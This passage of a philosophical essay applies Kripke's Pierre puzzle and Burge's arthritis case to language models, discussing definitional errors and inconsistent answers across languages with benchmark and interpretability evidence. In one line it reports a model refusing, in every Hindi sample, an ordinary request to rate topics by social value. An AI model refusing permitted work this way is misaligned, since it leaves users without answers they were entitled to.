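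One of GPT-5.2's mistakes is close to the arthritis patient's. The standard defines standby redundancy as the use of spare elements that stay inactive until a primary element fails. GPT-5.2 accepted an altered definition that omitted the primary element. But its explanation described the spare taking over when the primary element failed, so the model apparently had the right idea.

### Two opposite profiles

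The patient mostly applies "arthritis" correctly but defines it wrongly, whereas the models of 2025 usually defined concepts correctly but often misapplied them. A correct definition is good evidence that a person understands a concept, because few people learn definitions without also learning to use them. But a model's training text may have contained the definition of a haiku thousands of times. Titus (2024), in *Does ChatGPT have semantic understanding?*, argues that a system understands language only if the meanings of its internal states help to explain what it does. She thinks patterns in where words occur better explain the output of models like ChatGPT. Her explanation is most plausible for a stock definition, and less so for an invented example that meets several unusual conditions.

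The models were not in Mrs T's position either, since they got most of the tasks right. How much they understood depends on what understanding is. In *Machine understanding*, Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026) compare two programs that predict how far an object falls. One looks up stored observations and is right 83 per cent of the time, while the other calculates from a law of physics that ignores air resistance and is right 76 per cent of the time. The first program understands falling better if understanding consists in performance, but the second does if understanding consists in having the right internal structure. On that second account, test scores are only indirect evidence of understanding.

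### Four readings of one error

In one of the potemkin examples, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. When the testers asked it to write in that scheme, it used words that did not rhyme. When they asked about the result, it seemed to recognise this. If we assume, for the sake of argument, that GPT-4o has beliefs, we can interpret its error in at least four ways.

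GPT-4o may have had the ordinary concept of rhyme and a false belief about these words, like a reader who has never heard one of them spoken. In that case it should say that they rhyme, perhaps defend this with a wrong pronunciation, and change its answer when it learns the right one. It should also do well with other rhymes. But GPT-4o recognized that the words did not rhyme, which counts against this explanation.

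The model may instead have used the word "rhyme" for a different concept. Perhaps it counted words as rhyming when their endings were spelled alike, so that "cough" rhymed with "through". Its definition of ABAB would then only have looked correct, because it used "rhyme" in this deviant sense. If so, the model should make the same mistakes whether it is writing, classifying or editing, and however often someone repeats the question. A clear explanation of the ordinary meaning should correct them all at once.

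Wu and Xiao found errors that fit part of this pattern when a document gave familiar words special meanings. One contract used "Trademarks" to mean only the names on an attached list. Without that definition, GPT-5.6-terra wrongly answered that a distributor had to report misuse of a similar name that was not on the list. In another test, DeepSeek V4 Flash got 229 of 761 questions wrong and repeated the same wrong answer to 93 of them in all ten further attempts. Supplying the definitions raised its accuracy from 70 to 97 per cent. But these models were probably using the ordinary concept and did not know that the writer meant something else. A stable error that disappears once the model has the definition is therefore not enough to show that the model has an unusual concept of its own.

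Perhaps GPT-4o had no settled concept of rhyme. If so, its answers about the same pair of words would change with the task or the wording, no single rule would fit them, and explaining the definition would not make them much more consistent. Mancoridis and colleagues favour this kind of explanation for many of the errors they found, because models so often rejected their own examples. For the inconsistency to support this explanation, it should extend to clear cases, since people also waver about borderline ones.

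Finally, GPT-4o may have understood rhyme but failed to apply it while writing, as a fluent speaker can lose track of the grammar of a long sentence. A model may write most of a line before finding a rhyme to end it. If this was a lapse, GPT-4o should consistently reject the bad word, replace it with a good one, and make fewer mistakes in shorter poems or when it can reason first. Its recognition of the error fits this explanation well, but also fits the view that GPT-4o had no settled concept of rhyme. Asking about the same words in many different ways would help distinguish the two explanations.

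Reasoning before answering seems to reduce inconsistency. In the 2025 tests, DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, contradicted itself about 2 per cent of the time, compared with about 6 per cent for DeepSeek-V3. But R1 got 52 per cent of the edits wrong, compared with 36 per cent for V3, so lapses that reasoning can prevent are unlikely to explain all the errors. Mancoridis and Hitzig also found that the more consistent models were more likely to repeat medical mistakes that doctors had identified, so consistency does not guarantee accuracy.

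Each reading calls for a different belief report. If GPT-4o had a false belief, we can say it believed that the words rhymed. If it had a different concept, that report would be misleading, and we would need another word for the relation it had in mind. If it had no settled concept, there may be no that-clause that states what it believed. If the error was a lapse, GPT-4o may never have believed that the words rhymed, and Kripke's requirement that a speaker assent "on reflection" would keep us from inferring that it did.

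## One thinker, two languages, opposite assertions

The arthritis patient misuses a word, so a critic can always blame that mistake for our trouble in saying what he believes. Kripke's Pierre speaks French and English normally, without misusing any words. He is also sincere and reasons well, but we still reach a contradiction when we apply the disquotational and translation principles to what he says.

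### Pierre in France and in London

Pierre grows up in France and speaks only French. He hears about a famous distant city, "Londres", and based on what he hears, he says, "Londres est jolie." Later he moves to an unattractive district of London whose residents rarely leave it. None of his neighbours knows French, so he learns English by talking to them, without translating, and calls the city "London" as they do. He is unimpressed by what he sees and says in English, "London is not pretty." He assumes that this is not the city he heard about in France, so he still says "Londres est jolie" just as firmly.

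We can derive two belief reports from what he says:

1. Pierre sincerely assents, on reflection, to "Londres est jolie".
2. By the French disquotational principle, "Pierre croit que Londres est jolie" is true.
3. By the translation principle, Pierre believes that London is pretty.
4. Pierre sincerely assents, on reflection, to "London is not pretty".
5. By the English disquotational principle, Pierre believes that London is not pretty.

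According to these reports, Pierre has contradictory beliefs. Kripke can also derive a contradiction in our own account of him. Suppose Pierre and his neighbours think they have seen too little of London to judge the whole city. Pierre is then not inclined to assent to "London is pretty". The stronger, biconditional form of the disquotational principle implies that he does not believe that London is pretty, but his assent to the French sentence still implies that he does.

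Pierre is a normal speaker of both French and English, even though he doesn't know that "Londres" and "London" name the same city. His French was normal before he had heard a word of English, and his English is as good as his neighbours'. Speaking either language doesn't require knowing how to translate between them.

### Four ways to describe him

Kripke considers four possible descriptions of what Pierre believes while living in London. We could accept only the belief he expresses in English, only the one he expresses in French, neither, or both.

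Pierre seems never to have lost the belief he expresses in French, that London is pretty. Before he left France, he was like any other French speaker who says "Londres est jolie", so he must have believed it then. If his later life could show that he never did, we could not say what Marie, who has never left France, believes until we knew whether she would one day learn English. Anyone who denies that Pierre believes it now must therefore say that he lost the belief after he moved. But he still repeats everything he ever said in French and insists that he has not changed his mind.

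It is just as hard to deny that Pierre holds the belief he expresses in English. Apart from his French past, he is like his neighbours, who believe that London is not pretty. Kripke imagines an electric shock wiping out Pierre's memories of France and of French. We would then have to credit Pierre with his neighbours' belief. But a shock that only destroys memories can't give anyone a new belief, so he must have had it already. Denying that he holds either belief would raise both difficulties.

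If we keep both, we have to say that Pierre contradicts himself. Kripke supposes that Pierre is a leading logician, who would never let a contradiction in his beliefs pass. He could examine his two sentences for years without finding anything wrong, because he "lacks information, not logical acumen" and can't learn through logic alone that the two names stand for one city.

A change to the story makes the problem with this last option clearer. Suppose that in France Pierre said only that if New York is pretty, London is pretty too. In London he says, as before, that London is not pretty. Any student of logic can infer from these two premises that New York is not pretty. If we report Pierre's beliefs in the usual way, he believes both premises. Yet he would commit a fallacy if he drew the conclusion, since for all he knows the premises are about different cities.

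We could say that Pierre thinks the city he calls "Londres" is pretty and the city he calls "London" is not. Kripke accepts that this description may include every relevant fact, but it doesn't answer his question of whether Pierre believes that London is pretty.

### The same descriptions, and the same word

Pierre thinks of "Londres" as an enchanting foreign capital and of "London" as the dismal place where he lives, but Kripke shows that the puzzle can arise without any such difference. Pierre might learn "Platon" in France as the name of a major Greek philosopher, learn "Plato" in England in exactly the same way, and suppose that there were two such philosophers. He could then say in French that Plato was bald and in English that he was not.

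Pierre can make opposite assertions even if he associates both names with the same description and it fits only one thing. Suppose he has never been to England and identifies both "Londres" and "London" as the capital of England, where the Queen lives in Buckingham Palace. Someone shows him a photograph of a miserable area and tells him in English that it is part of London. He can still call "Londres" pretty and "London" not pretty, as long as he also concludes that "Angleterre" and "England" name two countries, each with its own queen and palace. To rule this out, a description theorist would have to replace "England" with a description too, and continue until no names or words for natural kinds remained. Kripke knows of no convincing reason to think anyone could do this.

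"Londres" is the French name for London, and students of French learn it as that, so it is hard to deny that it translates "London". A rule against translating names would leave us saying that Pierre believes that Londres is pretty, which is neither English nor French. We would also have to extend the rule to words for natural kinds. Pierre is no botanist, and he learned "hêtre" from trees in France and "beech" from different trees in England. He might wonder whether the trees he called "hêtres" were beeches or elms, and so assent to a French sentence while denying its English translation. Kripke doesn't think that the problem affects every word. He expects that Pierre would realise, if he reflected enough, that "médecin" and "doctor" apply to the same people.

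Another of Kripke's cases uses only English. Peter learns that "Paderewski" is the name of a famous pianist, and he assents to "Paderewski had musical talent." Later, among different people, he hears of a Polish nationalist leader and prime minister called Paderewski. Peter doubts that politicians are musical, concludes that two men had the same name, and assents to "Paderewski had no musical talent." In fact, the pianist and the politician were the same man. By itself, the disquotational principle for English implies that Peter believes both that Paderewski had musical talent and that he had none.

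Kripke thinks that calling "Paderewski" ambiguous in Peter's dialect, though not in ours, only moves the problem. When Peter had heard only of the pianist, he used the name as many other people do, and his later use would also be normal if we ignored the earlier one. We would still have to decide whether Peter's "Paderewski" translates into ours, which is as hard as deciding what Peter believes.

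### Responses to the puzzle

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitude Reports* traces the wider problem about belief reports to an 1892 paper by Frege. In Frege's view, a name refers to its bearer and also expresses a way of thinking of it. On this view, Pierre has two ways of thinking of London, so the propositions he believes do not contradict each other. This explains why he is rational and why he can't draw the conclusion about New York. It is less clear what the two ways are when he associates the same description with both names. His beliefs are also hard to report in English, because English speakers normally have only one name for the city and may not think of it in either of his ways.

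Segal (2006), in *Cognitive Content and Propositional Attitude Attributions*, answers this last difficulty by coining words. In his example, an Englishwoman named Sonia knows blackbirds from home. In Australia she sees brown birds that people there call "blackbirds" and takes them for a different family, though they are females of the English species. She would say in Australia that blackbirds typically have brown feathers, but would deny it in England. Segal reports her beliefs with two new words, one for her Australian use of "blackbird" and one for her English use. He thinks ordinary speakers do something similar when they say "Australian blackbirds" or put on an Australian accent. Coining words is a sensible way to report a confusion the reporter knows about, but a reporter who had met Sonia only in England would have no reason to do it.

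Millians, named after John Stuart Mill, hold that a name's only function is to refer to its bearer. On this view, "Cicero was bald" and "Tully was bald" express the same proposition, because "Cicero" and "Tully" name the same Roman orator. Philosophers such as David Kaplan and Nathan Salmon also distinguish what people believe from how they believe it. A Millian can then say that Pierre believes both a proposition and its negation, but in different ways, which keep him from noticing the conflict. But belief reports leave out how he holds these beliefs, which is what makes him rational. If Jones believes that Cicero was bald, the Millian must also say that Jones believes that Tully was bald, even if Jones sincerely denies it.

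Many philosophers thought that cases like Jones's refuted the Millians. Kripke thinks this was too quick, because Pierre's case leads to the same absurdity without replacing one English name with another. He adds an example in which the usual principles support both sides of the dispute over exchanging names. Hebrew has two names for Germany, "Ashkenaz" and "Germaniah". A Hebrew speaker might assent to a sentence with one name and reject the same sentence with the other, which suggests that we can't exchange them in reports of his beliefs. But both names translate into English as "Germany". If we translate a true report containing "Ashkenaz" into English and then back into Hebrew using "Germaniah", the translation principle implies that the result is also true. Kripke draws no conclusion either way. He thinks such cases strain our ordinary practice of attributing beliefs, perhaps until it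 breaks down.

Other philosophers think that the truth of a belief report depends on the conversation. According to Segal, a report is true if and only if the that-clause, as the reporter uses it, is similar enough in content to some belief the person has. How similar it must be depends on the standards of that conversation. When Pierre's old friends in France discuss which cities he admires, they can truly say, in French, that he believes London is pretty. If his London landlord says the same thing while guessing how Pierre would describe the neighbourhood to a visitor, the belief Pierre formed in France may not be similar enough to make his report true. On a related account, Pierre has two notions of London, and Kripke's story leads us to talk first about one and then about the other.

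If someone insists on a plain answer to whether Pierre believes that London is pretty, a defender of this approach can say that the question is incomplete. Segal compares the discomfort the question causes to that of being asked whether he lives in London, when he lives in London, England, and not in London, Ontario. The comparison is imperfect because Segal's example involves two cities and Pierre's involves only one. In Pierre's case, the context would have to determine which of his ways of thinking about London matters.

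Bach (2000), in *A Puzzle about Belief Reports*, rejects the assumption that a that-clause specifies exactly what someone believes. He thinks it only describes the belief and leaves open how the clause's proposition is related to it, just as saying that Ana drives a red car describes her car without identifying it. In *Do Belief Reports Report Beliefs?* (2000), he argues that the truth conditions of belief reports depend on context, and that this explains why people like Peter only seem to have contradictory beliefs. "Peter believes that Paderewski had musical talent" and "Peter believes that Paderewski had no musical talent" can both be true because each describes a more specific belief, and these beliefs don't conflict. *Is Belief a Propositional Attitude?* goes further and argues that some belief reports are true even though their that-clauses can't plausibly refer to any proposition.

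Bach's view applies widely, because nearly anyone could be in Peter's position with nearly any name. If that-clauses merely describe Peter's beliefs, they probably merely describe everyone else's too. This would explain why that-clauses usually work well, since most people who know the name "Paderewski" associate it with one man, and a rough description of what they believe about him is enough.

### The arthritis patient in France

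Brian Loar used cases of this kind against Burge in the 1980s. *Narrow content in the philosophy of mind* (Davies, 2009) recounts a version in which Pierre visits an attractive part of London and says in English, "London is pretty." He now agrees with what he said in French, and we would report both beliefs by saying that he believes London is pretty. But Loar thinks Pierre has two beliefs, because they would combine differently with his other beliefs. For example, Pierre might believe that Buckingham Palace is in "Londres" and not in "London". A bad experience in London might also make him give up one belief and keep the other.

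Loar then applied the idea to arthritis. Paul thinks he has a disease called "arthrite" in his thigh and ankles, but doesn't know that "arthrite" is the French word for arthritis. He also thinks he has "arthritis" in his ankles, which he takes to be a different disease. Either belief is enough to make "Paul believes that he has arthritis in his ankles" true. If a doctor persuaded him that he didn't have "arthritis" in his ankles, he would still think he had "arthrite" there and might go on treating it.

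In Segal's version of the story, Burge's patient, often called Alf, goes to France and learns to use "arthrite" competently, without realising that it translates "arthritis". He still says in English that he has arthritis in his thigh, but he rejects the French translation of that sentence.

Loar concluded that beliefs have two kinds of content. Social content is what a that-clause captures, and the public meanings of words determine it. Psychological content is how the thinker conceives things, and it explains what the thinker infers and does. Paul's two beliefs about his ankles have the same social content and different psychological contents. Loar thought there was only "a loose fit" between that-clauses and psychological content. He took Burge's argument to assume that two beliefs must have the same psychological content if the same that-clause is true of both, and must have different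 psychological contents if different that-clauses are true of them. He rejected both assumptions.

This allowed Loar to agree with Burge that a community's usage affects which belief reports are true, while denying that it affects the content that explains behaviour. The patient and his doctor both believe that the patient has arthritis in his ankles, so their beliefs share a social content, but they would act differently. Davies imagines giving each of them several syringes of cortisone. The doctor would inject the patient's ankles, while the patient would inject his thigh as well. We have to use different that-clauses to report the beliefs of the patient and his counterpart in the other community, but both would rub the same ointment on the same place.

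Derk Pereboom objected that the method of these examples can't compare different people's concepts. As Davies explains, Pereboom imagines an Englishman and a Frenchman who have exactly the same beliefs about arthritis and who reason and behave as similarly as speakers of two languages can. The Englishman could go to France, learn "arthrite" as the name of a separate disease and later discover his mistake. If this showed that the two words expressed different concepts for him, and we applied the same test between people, we would have to say that his original concept differed from the Frenchman's. Davies replies that the two men's concepts do differ, because each would respond differently if told he had the disease under the other man's name for it. But then hardly any French speaker could share a psychological content with an English speaker, which is hard to accept. Pereboom is right that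 the test shows only how one person's beliefs are separated from each other. But Loar doesn't need the test to distinguish the patient from his doctor, because the patient and the doctor already draw different conclusions about the thigh.

In *Loar's Compromised Internalism*, Pitt objects that Loar's view gives a single belief two contents that may contradict each other. In his example, Paul uses "cat" both for ordinary cats and for a giant salamander that he thinks mimics them. He sees an animal, takes it for a salamander and mutters about "that cat" stalking crickets. His aunt overhears him and reports that he believes a cat is stalking crickets. If her report is literally true, Paul's belief has the social content that a feline mammal is there and the psychological content that a feline amphibian is there. Pitt thinks this is implausible, and concludes that such a report can be natural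 and useful without being literally true. Loar could perhaps reply that only the social content settles whether the belief is true, and that the psychological content explains what Paul does. But then, if the animal is a cat, Paul's belief is true even though he is wrong about what he is looking at.

Pitt also denies Loar's claim that that-clauses can't capture psychological content. If Paul thinks that there is a feline amphibian by the bird bath, we can say exactly that. McKinsey, another internalist, agrees that belief reports give narrow content when they use only words whose own meanings are narrow. If Loar meant that no that-clause could capture psychological content, these replies show that he overstated his claim. But they don't help a listener who has heard only the word "cat" and doesn't know that Paul uses it in two ways.

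### Segal's stronger conclusion

Segal thinks the case of Alf in France shows that Burge was wrong, not merely that beliefs have a second kind of content. He divides the view he opposes into two theses, which he calls strong and weak consumerism because both treat speakers as consumers of public words. According to strong consumerism, each public word typically has a single cognitive content, and everyone who uses the word expresses that content. But "arthritis" and "arthrite" have the same public content, and Alf uses them with different cognitive contents, so the thesis is false. Segal considers this argument almost as strong as an informal philosophical argument can be.

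According to weak consumerism, experts help determine what a speaker's concept applies to, and a concept's cognitive content determines what it applies to. If so, Alf and his counterpart must have concepts with different cognitive contents, because their experts use "arthritis" differently. Segal replies that Alf means arthritis when he says "arthrite", so he means something else when he says "arthritis". We then have no good reason to think his English word expresses a concept that applies only to arthritis, or that his concept differs from his counterpart's. The concept also plays the same part in both men's reasoning. Segal admits that this argument is less conclusive than the other one.

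Segal extends the argument to Burge's example of a man who knows the definition of "sofa" but believes that sofas are really works of art or religious objects. Segal calls him Arthur and gives him a flatmate named Ban, from an invented country where the word for sofas is "navid". Ban convinces Arthur that the sofas in that country are for sitting on. Arthur learns the language and agrees that all navids are made for sitting on, but still denies that all sofas are. Segal concludes that Arthur expresses the ordinary concept of a sofa with "navid" and some other concept with "sofa". If Segal is right, Arthur does not have the simple false belief about sofas that Burge attributes to him.

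### The externalist reply

Buckley, in *Social Externalism, Segal and Contradictory Intuitions*, presents the argument in Segal's 2000 book as a conflict between two principles:

- Consumerism: if a speaker is minimally competent with a word and defers to others about it, she expresses the same concept with it as the experts do.
- The Fregean principle of difference: if a rational speaker sincerely and on reflection assents to "a is F" and "b is not F", she expresses different concepts with "a" and "b".

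Someone in Alf's position satisfies the conditions of both principles, so they can't both be true. Segal keeps the Fregean principle and rejects consumerism. Buckley replies that this assumes what Segal needs to prove. A rational person won't knowingly accept a contradiction, but the Fregean principle also requires that she can tell by reflection whether two of her thoughts have the same content. Externalists have reason to doubt this. Joseph Owens used the same conflict to argue in the opposite direction. He kept the disquotational principle, which he regarded as part of our ordinary understanding of belief, and concluded that people can't always discover by introspection that their beliefs contradict each other.

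Buckley suggests a way to keep part of both principles, based on Burge's distinction between a concept and the explanation of it that a person would give on reflection. Alf's two words express the same concept, as consumerism implies, but he would explain them differently, as the Fregean principle predicts. This proposal is close to Loar's division between social and psychological content. But Kripke's example of "Platon" and "Plato" is a problem for the proposal, because Pierre would explain both names in the same way, as belonging to a major Greek philosopher, and still keep the beliefs he expresses with each name separate. The explanations people can give are therefore not enough to predict how they will reason.

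Frances (2016) argues in *The Dual Concepts Objection to Content Externalism* that Segal's kind of argument proves too much. In his version, Alf says as a teenager that his uncle Bob had arthritis. At medical school he learns a lot about arthritis but comes to think that the word has two meanings, as "bank" does. He says "Uncle Bob had arthritis" when he remembers his childhood and "Uncle Bob didn't have arthritis" when he thinks about his studies. If his medical use of the word expresses the concept of arthritis, then his childhood use apparently expresses a different concept. If that concept has not changed since he was a teenager, he had no beliefs about arthritis then.

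Frances applies the same reasoning to gold. Suppose someone who knows little chemistry says that gold is yellow. A convincing scientist tells her that pure gold, the element with atomic number 79, is almost white. She concludes that there are two substances called "gold" and says that gold is yellow in one sense and not in the other. The same argument would imply that she had no beliefs about gold before the conversation, and that almost no one who lived before modern chemistry had any either, since someone could have confused them in the same way. That is absurd, so at least one step of the argument must fail for gold. Frances argues that no reading of "concept" makes the argument work for arthritis either.

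This is a strong reply to Segal, who wants to replace the contents that externalists attribute to people. It is much weaker against Loar. Frances says he is not addressing philosophers who use such cases only to argue for a second kind of content. Loar can accept that Alf's two words express one public concept and that Alf had beliefs about arthritis as a teenager. He needs to add only that Alf can have two states that we would report with the same that-clause but that lead him to different conclusions, and an externalist has no reason to deny that.

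### Correct reports and failed predictions

The problem can arise without a difference in languages or names. *Belief or consequences* describes Hal, who thinks that a number is prime if and only if it is one less than the cube of a natural number. He correctly calculates that 26 is 3³ − 1 and has exactly four factors, and he says that 26 is prime. It would be natural to report that Hal believes that 26 is prime. But someone who knew only that report would expect him to deny that 26 is divisible by 2 and to agree that 5 is prime, and he would do the opposite in both cases.

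A that-clause can therefore correctly specify what someone is right or wrong about without letting us predict how they will reason. For that, we also need to know which other beliefs they would combine with the one it reports. A person who says the same thing twice has usually expressed one belief, but Pierre and Paul show that there are exceptions. Similarly, if a language model says "Londres est jolie" to one user and "London is pretty" to another, the agreement between these sentences does not show that it has a single belief about London, even if it has beliefs. We would need to find out whether what it learns in one language affects the conclusions it draws in the other.

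## Models that answer differently in different languages

Pierre gives opposite answers in two languages because he doesn't know that "Londres" and "London" name the same city. Language models also give conflicting answers in different languages, and researchers have measured how often. If we applied Kripke's principles to those answers, we would have to say that many models have contradictory beliefs. Whether we should say so depends on why the answers conflict, and sometimes a model is just guessing in one of the languages.

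### Conflicting answers about facts

Ahmad, Seyedin and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Fact-Checking*, gave eight models 1,500 claims in English and seven other languages, including Arabic, Chinese and Turkish. Half the claims were true. Each model's score is the probability that it rates a random true claim as more likely to be true than a random false one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models averaged 0.87 in English and 0.82 in the other languages. Llama-3B, the smallest, scored 0.86 in English but only 0.52 in Arabic. The gap was much smaller for large models, at 0.014 for Llama-70B. Even so, when a model judged a claim correctly in English, it misjudged the same claim in another language about 16 per cent of the time, on average.

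Park, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *SWORD*, took 500 facts from the database Wikidata and made four false versions of each by swapping in a different subject or object. They asked five models to judge the statements in six European languages, Korean and Japanese. On the true statements alone, Llama 3.1 8B seemed better in Korean, where it accepted 88 per cent, than in English, where it accepted 80 per cent. But it rejected only 25 per cent of the false statements with a random subject in Korean, compared with 70 per cent in English.

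The model probably tended to answer "true" in Korean regardless of the statement. If so, its answers were hardly assent, and there is no conflict of beliefs to explain. Applying the disquotational principle to those answers would credit the model with hundreds of absurd beliefs, many of which it denies in English. Park and colleagues did not find this drop in Gemini 2.5 Flash or two Qwen3 models, although Gemini may have had an advantage because it had also written the test sentences.

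Two answers can also conflict by chance, because sampling varies the output. *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (2026) allowed for this by drawing 20 answers to each question from four open models and comparing how often each answer came up. The answers still varied systematically across languages.

### How far newer models have closed the gap

Bajpai, Briakou and colleagues (2026), in *Are Multilingual Models Improving?*, tested 20 models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Flash. They asked each question ten times per language and estimated how much of a model's success in a source language, usually English, carried over to the others. A score of 1 means all of it carried over. The median score rose from 0.90 in older models to 0.97 in newer ones on school mathematics, and from 0.75 to 0.93 on multiple-choice questions that require both knowledge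 and reasoning.

Bajpai and colleagues found no such improvement on ECLeKTic, a test of facts from Wikipedia articles that exist in only one language. *ECLeKTic* (2025) reported that the best model at the time answered only 41.3 per cent of the examples correctly in both the original language and another one. Bajpai and colleagues also found that more knowledge carried over between languages with the same script (0.79) than between languages with different scripts (0.62). On the other two tests, script made almost no difference. Newer models have therefore nearly closed the gap between languages in reasoning, but not in recalling obscure facts. Bajpai and colleagues think the remaining gap matters less in practice now that models can search the web. It still matters for attributing beliefs, because looking up a fact doesn't show that the model already believed it.

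Other tests show that the gap varies by model and task. On the commonsense questions in *BrainBench* (2026), GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning scored 8.3 percentage points lower in Chinese than in English, while Claude Opus 4.6 scored 6 points higher. On the longer agent tasks in *OmnilingualGAIA2* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 scored 9.1 points lower outside English when one success in three attempts was enough, and 17.5 points lower when all three had to succeed. It could often do the task in other languages, but less reliably than in English.

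### Judgements about know-how and values

A model that names the right capital in one language and the wrong one in another has made a mistake. In *Cross-linguistic disagreement as a conflict of semantic alignment norms in multilingual AI*, Mizumoto, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) instead studied questions on which speakers of two languages disagree. In one story, someone who has never skied learns about skiing from books and videos. In an earlier survey, 68 per cent of Japanese speakers and 19 per cent of English speakers said that this person knows how to ski. In another story, someone gains the ability to sing well by artificial means, without training. For this story, 17 per cent of Japanese speakers and 79 per cent of English speakers said that the person has the know-how.

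In 2024 Mizumoto and colleagues put these stories to four chatbots, at least five times in each language. Microsoft's Copilot always gave the majority view of English speakers when asked in English and that of Japanese speakers when asked in Japanese. ChatGPT-4o answered "no" to both stories in both languages. Both products used GPT-4o, so the difference presumably comes from how each company adapted it. When the researchers queried GPT-4o directly about a similar story involving cycling, it answered "yes" all 20 times in English and 12 times out of 100 in Japanese.

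The translation principle is needed to conclude that Copilot both believes and disbelieves that the reader of ski manuals knows how to ski, and the principle is in doubt here. Mizumoto and colleagues argue that the usual Japanese expression is the correct translation of "knows how to", even though the two apply to different people. On their view, a correct translation of a true English sentence can be false. Kripke could reply that such a translation doesn't preserve content, so his principle doesn't cover it. Either way, Copilot's answers need not contradict each other, just as a traveller can say in London that the first floor is upstairs and in New York that it is at street level without changing her mind about buildings.

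The evidence about values is more recent but more limited. *Do frontier LLMs still express different values in different languages?*, a 2026 forum post, compared Claude Opus 4.6, the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and the smaller GPT-5.4-mini in four languages. Its author asked each model to rate topics from 0 to 100 by "how important and positive they are for society", and took 20 samples per prompt. When prompted in Arabic, the models generally rated homosexuality, premarital sex and abortion lower, and Islam, Christianity and religion in general higher. Ratings of democracy, free speech and gender equality varied less. In Hindi, Sonnet 4.6 refused to answer in every one of the 20 samples.

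The two larger models varied more between languages than the two smaller ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. The author warns that the translations are imperfect and that the results do not prove that a model has a coherent set of values for each language. A model might also take "society" in an Arabic prompt to mean an Arabic-speaking society, in which case its English and Arabic ratings would be answers to different questions.

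### Shared and separate spaces inside the models

Two studies from 2025 used the logit lens to look for the source of the conflicts inside models, and their findings seem to disagree. A model normally converts the numbers from its last layer into probabilities for the next token. The logit lens applies the same conversion to earlier layers, which gives a rough idea of what the model would output if it stopped there.

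Wang, Adel and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Multilinguality*, tested LLaMA2-7B in 12 languages and BLOOM-560M in seven, using 2,619 simple facts. In their middle layers, the models represented the same question in very similar ways across languages, which Wang and colleagues call a shared concept space. In LLaMA2, the representations separated at about layer 28 of 32, where the model began to prepare an answer in the language of the question. Many errors arose during this late step. For example, when asked in Chinese for the capital of Canada, LLaMA2 output the Chinese word for Toronto, even though Wang and colleagues could read the correct answer, "Ottawa", in English from its middle layers.

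They then replaced the final layers with a linear calculation fitted to examples that the model answered correctly. Average accuracy rose from 71 to 76 per cent for LLaMA2 and from 43 to 52 per cent for BLOOM. This is better evidence than the logit lens alone, because it shows that bypassing the late step prevents some of the errors.

Lim, Aji and Cohn (2025), in *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance*, gave multiple-choice questions to three sizes each of Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5. At each layer they compared the probability of the answers in the language of the question with the probability of their English translations. In the smaller Gemma models, the English answers were more probable in the middle layers. In the largest, with 27 billion parameters, the answers in the language of the question were more probable from layer 22 onwards. Lim and colleagues conclude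 that larger models rely more on a separate region, or subspace, for each language. The more a model relied on these subspaces, the less its answers tended to agree across languages, although this link was weaker in larger models.

They also shifted the models' activations towards English. This made small models more accurate and more consistent with their English answers. The effect on large models was weaker, and Qwen 32B showed signs of becoming more consistent but less accurate.

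The findings are largely compatible. Wang and colleagues studied fairly small models, and the small Gemma models also worked in a shared space before moving to a particular language near the end. The tasks also differed, and recalling the name of a capital may need less processing in the language of the question than reading a passage and choosing between four answers. But the studies explain the inconsistent answers differently. One attributes them to the conversion of a shared answer into a particular language, and the other to a failure to share information in the first place.

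Ahmad and colleagues trained a probe, a small classifier that tries to tell true claims from false ones using only a model's internal activations. On Llama-3B in Arabic, the probe scored 0.87, even though the model's own verdicts were close to chance. Across all eight models, it scored 0.94 in English and 0.91 in the other languages. They attribute slightly more than half of the gap between languages to weaker information in the activations, and the rest to the models' failure to use the information that was there.

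They could also correct much of this failure by shifting and rotating each language's activations to line up with the English ones. Llama-3B's score in Arabic rose from 0.52 to 0.84. A shift and rotation can't add information about whether a particular claim is true, so the model must already have had information it was not using. When the researchers paired Arabic and English claims at random, the correction made the models worse. This suggests how both 2025 studies could be right, since two languages can occupy separate subspaces that hold much the same information in different orientations.

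None of this settles whether large models store facts separately for each language. The logit lens shows which words an activation is close to, but a model could use a single store of facts while its activations stay close to Japanese words. A more direct test would be to teach a model a new fact in one language and see whether its answers change in the others.

### How the comparison with Pierre fails

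If asked, a chatbot will usually say that Londres is London. *Separating form and meaning* (Ohmer, Bruni and Hupkes 2023) used this ability to translate in an early test of GPT-3.5's consistency. The paper treats languages as different Fregean senses, or ways of presenting the same meaning. The model judged whether two sentences meant the same, translated the sentences and the instructions into another language, then judged its own translations. Its verdicts agreed 84 per cent of the time between English and German and 76 per cent between English and Chinese, although the translations were good. The model is now old, but the experiment shows that a system can contradict itself between languages even when it can translate between them.

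Pierre is rational because he doesn't know that Londres is London. Someone who knows this and still calls the city pretty in French and not pretty in English has contradicted herself, changed her mind, or failed to think of one answer while giving the other. A model's two answers usually come from separate conversations, so neither is part of the input when the model produces the other. Kripke's principle requires assent "on reflection", so we can avoid the contradiction by denying that the model's assent met this condition. We can't avoid it this way in Pierre's case, because reflection alone would never show him that Londres is London.

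We could try to prompt the missing reflection by showing a model both answers and asking which it accepts. But if it chose one, it might only be complying with what the user seemed to want. A stable choice that also changed what the model said in later conversations would be better evidence, but a model with fixed weights and no memory between conversations can't provide that.

*On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency* (2025) covers 12 models and 17 languages. According to Ahmad and colleagues' summary, the study links consistency to how well a model aligns the names of things across languages, and improves consistency by adding the subject's English name to the prompt. A model might therefore translate "Londres" correctly when asked but still fail to connect a question about Londres with what it learned about London. It would then resemble Paul in Loar's example, whose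 beliefs about "arthrite" and "arthritis" lead him to different conclusions.

### Four explanations

If models have beliefs, a model that gives conflicting answers in different languages might have one belief that it expresses badly in some of them. It might instead store a separate belief for each language. Or it might fit its answers to the audience that each language suggests, whatever it believes.

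The remaining explanation is fragmentation, the view that a mind can hold a belief that guides what it does in some contexts but is unavailable in others. The philosopher David Lewis believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. He used different beliefs on different occasions and did not notice the conflict until he brought them together. For a language model, the language of a question could be one of the contexts that affect which beliefs are available.

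These explanations make different predictions about two kinds of test:

| Explanation | Prompt to translate, answer and translate back | Reasoning in several languages |
|---|---|---|
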